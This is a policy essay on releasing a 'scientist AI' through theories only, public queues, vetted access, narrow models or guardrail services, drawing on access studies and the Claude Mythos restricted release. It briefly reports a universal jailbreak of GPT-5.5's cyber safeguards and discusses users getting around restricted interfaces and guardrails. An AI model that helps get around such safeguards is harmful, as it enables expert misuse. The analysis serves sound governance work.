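Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied 108 papers whose materials moved from three specialised collections to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest public collection of its kind. Two of the collections had to leave their host institutions in the early 1980s because of funding problems there, and the third moved in the 1990s after its curator changed jobs, so the moves were unrelated to demand for the materials. For comparison, Furman and Stern matched each paper with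 a closely related one from the same journal and year.

The papers with deposited materials received roughly twice as many citations as their partners even apart from any effect of the move, so simply comparing the two groups would have overstated the public collection's effect. Furman and Stern instead measured how each paper's citations changed after the move, adjusting for its age and the calendar year. Citations rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the method. They showed no clear upward trend before the move, so growing interest in the papers probably doesn't explain the increase.

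These figures give a rough idea of how much follow-on research would survive without easy access:

1 ÷ 2.35 ≈ 43% to 1 ÷ 1.57 ≈ 64%

A paper that would get 100 citations with its materials in the public collection would get about 43 to 64 if they weren't there.

The new citations do not seem to have come at the expense of other papers, since the same scientists' closely related papers also gained citations. The increase came from papers that spanned several fields. Citations from these papers more than doubled, while citations from papers in a single field fell slightly. The overall increase grew from about 40% soon after the deposit to more than 125% ten years later, although part of this growth may reflect differences in how the two groups of papers aged.

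Some of the benefit came from trust. Biologists had discovered that dozens of widely used cell lines were contaminated with HeLa, an especially vigorous line, which cast doubt on years of cancer research. The public collection tests its materials before sending them out. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations rose by 70% for papers in leading journals and by 116% for papers in lesser-known ones. The rise may have been larger for the lesser-known journals because readers had been less sure of their papers. An operator could have outside laboratories check its theories before publication, which would provide some of this assurance without opening its model.

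The result is hard to apply to a scientist AI, mainly because biologists could already get the materials from the smaller collections. Furman and Stern compared easier access with harder access, while a theories-only release would leave outsiders with no access to the AI, so the loss could be greater than they found. But it could also be smaller, because readers can work out some of a theory's consequences with a public AI model or a simulation, whereas they can't grow cells from a paper.

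### Engineered mice and the variety of research

Furman and Stern's result suggests that easier access brings in people from other fields. A study of laboratory mice tested this more directly. DuPont controlled the patents on two important methods for engineering mice. One, called Cre-lox, lets researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and the other produces mice that are prone to cancer. The company had restricted how academics could use and share the animals. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that removed much of this burden, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

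*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on mice covered by the agreements with research on other engineered mice, before and after the change. Each mouse was linked to a published paper. Follow-on research increased significantly, mainly because scientists explored a wider range of directions. More new researchers also entered the field.

*Of Mice and Academics* reports that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements let others use their mice more freely. This is encouraging for openness among academics, who earn credit when others use their work. But a company that had spent billions on a scientist AI might respond differently if it had to give access away.

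The comparison depends on the assumption that research using both groups of mice would have followed similar trends without the agreements. If Cre-lox was becoming more useful for unrelated reasons, some of the increase would have happened anyway. As with the cell lines, scientists already had some access before the change.

Access to the tool widened the range of research on mice but narrowed the range of openings played in Go. The purpose of the tool may explain the difference. Go players all want to win, and they consulted similar programs about the same empty board, so they got similar advice. Scientists can use the same kind of mouse to study cancer, diabetes or memory. With a scientist AI, people who ask a common question would probably converge on its answer, which is good if the answer is right. People with their own data and problems would be more likely to go in new directions,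 but they couldn't ask the AI their own questions if only its theories were released.

### Restrictions on the human genome

The terms of publication, like access to a tool, can limit what people do with a discovery, as two studies of the human genome show. Around 2000, the company Celera was racing a public project to read all human DNA. The public project released its data to everyone at once. Celera let academics see its sequences but not pass them on, and it charged companies for commercial use. By 2003 the public project had sequenced the same genes, which ended Celera's control over them.

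In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that had been public from the start. She counted papers on the effects of each gene and checked whether a diagnostic test was available. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The effect lasted for years, even though the restrictions applied for two years at most.

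The main worry is that the public project may have reached the most promising genes first and left Celera with less interesting ones. Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them picked up after they became public. This makes it less likely that the quality of the genes explains the whole difference.

By contrast, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), by Bhaven Sampat and Williams, found that gene patents had, on average, little or no effect on later research and product development. Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so an application's success depends partly on luck. Particular patents may still have blocked particular tests.

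A likely reason for the contrast is that a patent application makes the sequence public, so scientists could read it, copy it and often work with the gene without asking anyone. Celera's contracts restricted the data themselves. If that explanation is right, an operator could patent the drugs it develops without doing much harm to research. But it would lose part of the benefit of its theories if it published them under terms that stopped readers from sharing or building on them.

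Both studies examine conditions on published information, and neither involved a tool that could answer new questions. Under Celera's terms, 70% to 80% of the follow-on research still took place. We can't conclude that as much would take place if access to a scientist AI were closed, because a scientist who accepted Celera's terms could see the whole sequence of a gene.

### From follow-on research to total benefit

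Apart from the Go studies, all of this evidence counts follow-on research or products, mostly through papers and citations, which are imperfect measures even of research. *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* (Dorantes Gilardi, 2025) examined collections of human samples and health data. On average, 41% of the articles cited none of the papers that describe the collection, so citation counts can miss much of its use. Collections that were more open to outside researchers tended to have more impact, but this is only a correlation. A valuable collection may also attract more outsiders and more money.

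The bigger gap in the citations is use outside research. A health officer who clears out grain stores and a farmer who asks about her own risk will probably never publish a paper, so neither use appears there.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *D* be the benefit of using the published theories directly, *F* the benefit of the research that outsiders can do by reading them, *g* the proportion by which access would increase that research, and *U* the benefit of all the other questions outsiders would ask. Then

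share of the benefit that survives = (*D* + *F*) ÷ (*D* + *F* × (1 + *g*) + *U*)

Furman and Stern's results suggest that *g* is between 0.57 and 1.35, if we treat all citations as equally valuable. In the table, *F* is 1 and the values of the other variables are invented.

| Direct use of theories (*D*) | Other outside questions (*U*) | Share that survives if *g* = 0.57 | Share that survives if *g* = 1.35 |
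|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64% | 43% |
| 4 | 0 | 90% | 79% |
| 4 | 5 | 47% | 44% |
| 0 | 5 | 15% | 14% |

The share ranges from 14% to 90%, and most of the variation comes from *D* and *U*, which none of the studies measured. People who believe that most of the value comes from a few discoveries expect a large *D* and a small *U*, while those who believe it comes from tailored answers expect the opposite. Better estimates of *g* would do little to settle this disagreement.

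A scientist AI would also be a much more general tool than any in these studies. A cell line helps with questions about that kind of cell, and Leela Zero can judge only Go positions. A system that can answer almost any question might increase research by far more than 135%, because a scientist could use it to choose an experiment, interpret the result and plan the next one. Readers without access to it could close some of that gap with public AI models.

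A direct test would give one group of scientists the published theories and another group both the theories and the model, with both groups free to use public AI. The six months before DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code were close to such a test, but many biologists could use the restricted server, and nobody had assigned access at random. An operator without room for every applicant could choose among equally qualified scientists by lottery, then compare those who got access with those who didn't a few years later. To learn about *D* and *U*, it would have to include hospitals and farming districts in the lottery and record how many people they helped as well as what they published.

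## Arrangements between theories only and open access

Between publishing only a scientist AI's theories and opening the model to everyone, an operator has several ways to decide what people with access may ask and what happens to everyone else's questions. A lottery could choose between two equally qualified applicants for access, but it wouldn't settle either of these issues.

### What an operator gains by closing the model

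Bengio and colleagues accept that people with bad goals could misuse a system that has no goals of its own. They could use its theories and answers to design weapons or to manipulate voters. They could also run it as an agent by feeding the result of each step back in as the next question. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user might do this by accident.

Tailored answers help harmful users for the same reason they help everyone else. People can rarely learn from a general theory how to get past a particular obstacle, and many harmful plans fail at such an obstacle. If a model can diagnose a problem with a farmer's grain store from her description, it can also diagnose why a poisoner's last attempt failed. The operator of a closed model therefore withholds the same tailored answers that make outsiders' questions valuable.

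*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why publishing only part of a technology is often a poor way to control it. Selective disclosure works well for facts such as medical records, because the owner can reveal some and keep others private, but it works badly for instructions, which have many good and bad uses. People either know too little to use the technology or enough to use it however they like. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who couldn't replace that code couldn't use the chatbot, while those who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

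A theories-only release resembles this case, since it withholds the inference machine and outsiders may be able to build another. But many theories are closer to facts than to instructions. The finding that a mould causes a liver disease mostly helps people avoid the mould. An operator could publish that finding with little worry and still withhold an account of how to make the mould's toxin stronger. The operator would have to choose carefully which theories to publish, because readers can pass them on and nobody can take them back.

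### Lending the tool without handing it over

Shevlane's alternative is *structured access*, in which a developer lets people use an AI system under controlled conditions without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. Mediated access is one form of this. It needs two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop people from removing the use controls or training a copy that lacks them. Both are much easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's machines, because the developer can watch how people use it, change the rules and cut off anyone who breaks them.

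Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that outsiders could use only through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Similar controls existed before GPT-3. Laboratories that make DNA to order screen each request, so a biologist can get a harmless sequence without owning a machine that could make a dangerous one.

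### Five arrangements

An operator could add a *public queue* to a theories-only release, which is the most closed arrangement. Anyone could submit a question, a panel would choose which ones to put to the model, and everybody could read the answers. Bulk answers cover only what the operator expects people to ask, whereas a queue lets a health officer ask about a disease the operator has never heard of. The safety check is also simpler, because the panel needs to judge only whether an answer is safe for the whole world to read and doesn't have to find out who is asking or why.

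The queue would not help a hospital with confidential records or a doctor who needs an answer within the hour. Its capacity would also be small. At half an hour per question, 20 reviewers working 1,600 hours a year could handle 64,000 questions, which might be enough for the world's health agencies but not for its farmers. Still, the list of submitted questions, including the rejected ones, would show what outsiders want to know, which is the evidence most lacking in the debate over how much value is lost by keeping a model closed.

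Mediated access for vetted users restores much more of the AI's value. Approved people send private questions and get private answers, so a chemist can ask follow-up questions and a hospital can include a patient's history. The operator can check the person, the purpose, each question or all three. People who can't prove who they are or why they need the model don't get access, and those who do have to let the operator monitor them.

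*Narrow models* avoid some of that monitoring. The operator uses the general model to produce training examples in one field, such as grain storage, and trains a smaller network on them. Bengio and colleagues expect such a network to inherit some of the general model's ability to handle new cases, with knowledge limited to its own field. They think narrow models may be enough for much of science at present, since most investigations stay within one field. A hospital could run one on its own computers without sending out any records.

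A narrow model can still be dangerous, because a small model of toxins could do more harm than a large model of everything else. Users can also retrain a downloaded model, and the operator can't take it back. Shevlane describes a different way to narrow a system, in which the operator keeps the general model and gives users a restricted interface to it, such as a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The operator can close that interface at any time, but a user who gets around the restriction can use the full model.

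In the last arrangement, the operator or a trusted partner runs a guardrail service that checks other companies' agents. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so the operator couldn't protect itself by offering a weaker version. Companies would also have to reveal their agents' plans to whoever runs the service.

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Benefits that return | Main failures |
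|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theories only | The operator's questions and data | The operator | Reports, formulas, code | Shared discoveries and some follow-on research | No answers about private cases; no recall |
| Theories and a public queue | Questions that people are willing to make public | A panel | Published answers | Needs the operator didn't know about | Slow and small; unsuited to confidential data |
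| Mediated access for vetted users | Private questions and data | The operator or a licensing body | Private answers | Most tailored answers and research | Wrongful refusals, impostors, monitoring |
| Narrow models | Questions in one field | The operator chooses the fields, users the questions | Answers from a smaller model | Private, fast answers to common kinds of question | Problems that cross fields; no recall of downloaded copies |
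| Guardrail service | An agent's proposed actions | The operator or a trusted partner | Allow or block | Safer use of agents | No new knowledge; users must reveal their plans |

An operator can combine these arrangements and choose differently for each field. It might release a narrow model of grain storage, vet people who ask about liver drugs, and publish only a warning about the most dangerous toxins.

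### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried something close to mediated access in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that could find and exploit software security flaws on its own. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to defenders first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 other launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

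Anthropic published the first results on May 22 in its update *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, which made everyone who installed that version safer. A software fix is like a published discovery in that one organisation uses the model and millions of people benefit. By contrast, when a partner bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, the bank and its customer were protected, but outsiders learned nothing they could use.

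Public records show some of the wider effect. Epoch AI counted the flaws published by 21 major software organisations and found more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before the announcement. Mythos didn't cause all of the increase, since OpenAI had begun a similar effort and more people were looking for flaws.

The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, mostly received findings without access to the model. Anthropic scanned their code itself and sent them reports. By May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes (6%), according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes (12%), according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

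Companies that could run a model on their own code moved faster. Anthropic also sells a security tool that uses its public models. In the tool's first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to fix more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the volunteers had fixed by November. But labour explains this difference better than access does. Anthropic attributes much of it to companies fixing their own code, while reports to volunteers go through a slower process. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes as fast as reports arrived. More access to Mythos would have helped them only if Mythos had also done some of that work.

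The restriction could give defenders only a limited time. Later in April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged it only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A few months help a great deal if defenders can use them to remove the danger, as they can by fixing a flaw, but help less in a field where attackers will still have the advantage when the next model arrives.

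Anthropic has since moved to two levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public can use Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. This is the best evidence so far that an operator can give everyone most of a model's scientific value while withholding a small dangerous part. However, the test may include few tasks close to dangerous biology. Researchers would be more likely to run into the safeguards in protein design, for which Anthropic gives a score for Mythos but not for Fable.

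### Slow and mistaken screening

Any form of mediated access will turn away some honest people and let in some dangerous ones. To see how much this matters, let *B* be the benefit if every honest outsider could question the model, and *H* the expected harm if every malicious one could. If screening admits a share *h* of honest use and a share *m* of malicious use, the net gain over theories alone is

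open access: *B* − *H*

screened access: *h* × *B* − *m* × *H*

Screened access beats theories alone when *H*/*B* is below *h*/*m*, and beats open access when *H*/*B* is above (1 − *h*)/(1 − *m*). If screening admits 80% of honest use and 5% of malicious use, screened access is the best choice when the potential harm is between about 0.2 and 16 times the potential benefit. If it admits half of malicious use instead, the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 1.6 times. An operator therefore has a strong reason to offer screened access if it can tell honest and malicious users apart fairly well. Otherwise, it will often do better to open the model completely or close it.

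The formula overstates how well screening works in the most dangerous fields, because a single successful attack there may do most of the harm and the most capable attackers are also the most likely to get past a check. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed six hours of expert work to find a *universal jailbreak* for GPT-5.5, a way of prompting the model that defeated its safeguards against cyber misuse in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Automatic filters may therefore stop most casual misuse but very little expert misuse, so there is reason to vet people as well as their questions in those fields.

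Vetting takes time and people. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November 2, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms checked whether each finding was correct, which is often easier than judging a stranger's intentions. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the programme was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. Even if the true number was only 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of those who needed it.

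Delay is easier to reduce than error. The operator could give everyone a filtered version at once and let people apply for the rest, as Anthropic now does. It could let universities or medical boards vouch for their own members, and it could hear appeals. It could also admit more people at the start, provided it watches for misuse and suspends those responsible, although suspension comes too late to stop someone who needed only one answer.

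Monitoring creates a problem for people with confidential data. By default, Anthropic keeps what people send to its Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. It plans to offer large customers automatic checks on data that stays in their own systems. With similar checks, a hospital could use a scientist AI without giving the operator a copy of its records, but it would still have to let the operator's software inspect them.

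### Whose questions the model answers

The operator decides what a closed model works on, and even a careful operator will leave people out. Anthropic chose its new partners in June largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but a farming district with an unusual liver disease would never get access under the same rule.

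A public queue would help, since it would at least make the operator aware of the district. The operator could also reserve a fixed share of computing power for questions chosen by others or by lottery. Shevlane suggested a central hub that would host many developers' models, where experts would decide who could use what under one set of rules. Developers would then not choose who uses the models they build. The hub would still need money to run the models, and whoever provided it could influence which questions were chosen.

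### Checking a model from outside

Readers of a published theory can test its predictions, but they can't see what the operator left out or how often the model was wrong. The security expert Bruce Schneier raised this problem about Mythos in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He pointed out that almost none of the reported flaws had been fixed and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic had a reason to wait, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The operator of a scientist AI would often have a similar reason to withhold details, and the public would be just as unable to tell whether that was the real reason.

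Later checks show that outsiders did need to review the findings. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source software flaws that Mythos had rated as serious. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as serious. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a batch of reports that included three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one real vulnerability. If the design works, a scientist AI should give better probabilities, but outsiders would need evidence of that too.

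Anthropic's dashboard includes a partial solution. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, and changing a single word of the details would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that they haven't changed. The list had 7,349 entries on November 2. The hashes of withdrawn entries stay on the list, so Anthropic can't quietly delete its mistakes.

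An operator could do the same with forecasts. It could publish the hash of 1,000 predictions about next year's disease outbreaks, then reveal the predictions a year later and let anyone score them. This would stop the operator from rewriting its forecasts after the event, but the operator could still forecast only easy things, so an outside body should choose the questions. Shevlane also describes a way to examine the model itself, in which researchers send the developer an inspection program to run and the developer returns the results. Unless an inspector were present, the researchers would have to trust the developer to run the program on the right model.

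### Power over who gets access

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists three catastrophic risks of advanced AI: weak actors using it to cause chaos, strong actors using it to concentrate power, and humans losing control of it. Closing a model reduces the danger from weak actors but can add to the danger from strong ones. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) similarly argues that restricted access to existing models strengthens the hold of a few large companies.

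The Mythos release made this worry concrete. Anthropic alone decided who would get the model. Central banks and intelligence agencies outside the US feared they were at a disadvantage, and the US agency that defends civilian networks reportedly had no access either, according to Transformer. "What about all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access?" Bengio asked in an interview with Fortune (2026).

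Shevlane doubted that open access would solve this. It lets each user use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. It may also help the powerful most. If everybody could buy handcuffs, the police would still hold the power to arrest people, and a worker who downloads surveillance software can't use it on the boss. Shevlane preferred structured access, with governments or independent bodies setting the rules. The argument is good for tools that work only for people with authority, money or data, but weaker for a scientist AI, because a farmer needs no authority over anyone to benefit from learning her own risk.

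Government control also has drawbacks for users. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's newest models at the time. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Users lost the tool during the suspension, but the flaws they had already fixed stayed fixed. Likewise, nobody can recall a published theory. This makes it risky to release, but also more dependable than access to a model for anyone who isn't on good terms with the operator or its government.

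The same trade-off arises when countries consider how to share the gains from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. Sharing access may be fairly practical, but it requires safeguards against misuse and can leave countries dependent on a supplier that might use the arrangement to pressure them. Sharing money is more flexible and reveals nothing about how to design a weapon, but it also provides no medical diagnoses. Published theories don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. They create less dependence than access does and provide knowledge that money may not buy, but readers must do the hardest calculations themselves.

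Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, propose combining wider access and redistribution with measures to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Others doubt that sharing will change who holds power. Tech Policy Press points to global health, where countries that supplied genetic material for research have usually not received the resulting benefits. The same could happen to a farming district that sends its medical records to a closed model, so it would do well to ask for a right to answers in return for its data.

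### Bengio's proposal for shared control

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that technical measures alone can't prevent misuse, and also called for laws and treaties. By April 2026 Bengio had come to think that a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than humans losing control of AI, partly because he now saw a technical way to prevent the loss of control. In the interview with Wiblin, he outlined a simple treaty under which countries that develop advanced AI would do so safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. A group of countries could begin and others join later. No single company or government would decide how to use the most powerful systems.

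For a scientist AI, this would mean that a joint body, rather than the company that built the model, would choose among the five arrangements. Suppose, as an invented example of screening, that a single reviewer wrongly approves 10% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones. If five countries each appoint such a reviewer and the majority decides, both error rates fall to about 0.9%. If all five must approve a request, almost no dangerous request gets through, but the group refuses 41% of harmless ones. A majority vote is much better than a single decision-maker or a veto for every member, as long as the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Reviewers who all relied on the operator's safety tests would tend to make the same mistakes.

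The members would also have to decide where to keep the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers two options for a US-led alliance. One central organisation could answer questions from users in every member country, or each country could receive a copy to run and adapt. With a central model, the members could enforce one set of rules and suspend a user everywhere at once, but the host country could cut off the others. Separate copies would protect members from this and give them faster service, but thieves would have more places to steal the model from, and any member could remove the guardrails from its copy.

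Paying for the model may be easier than agreeing on how to run it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries other than the two leaders pool their computing power, specialised data and research. Such a group could plausibly raise the billions that LawZero lacks, but it would have limited influence over companies elsewhere. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes a remark that nothing would happen if Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a pause in AI development. A coalition that built its own scientist AI would at least control that one, and could publish the AI's theories for everyone while members decided whom to trust with the model.
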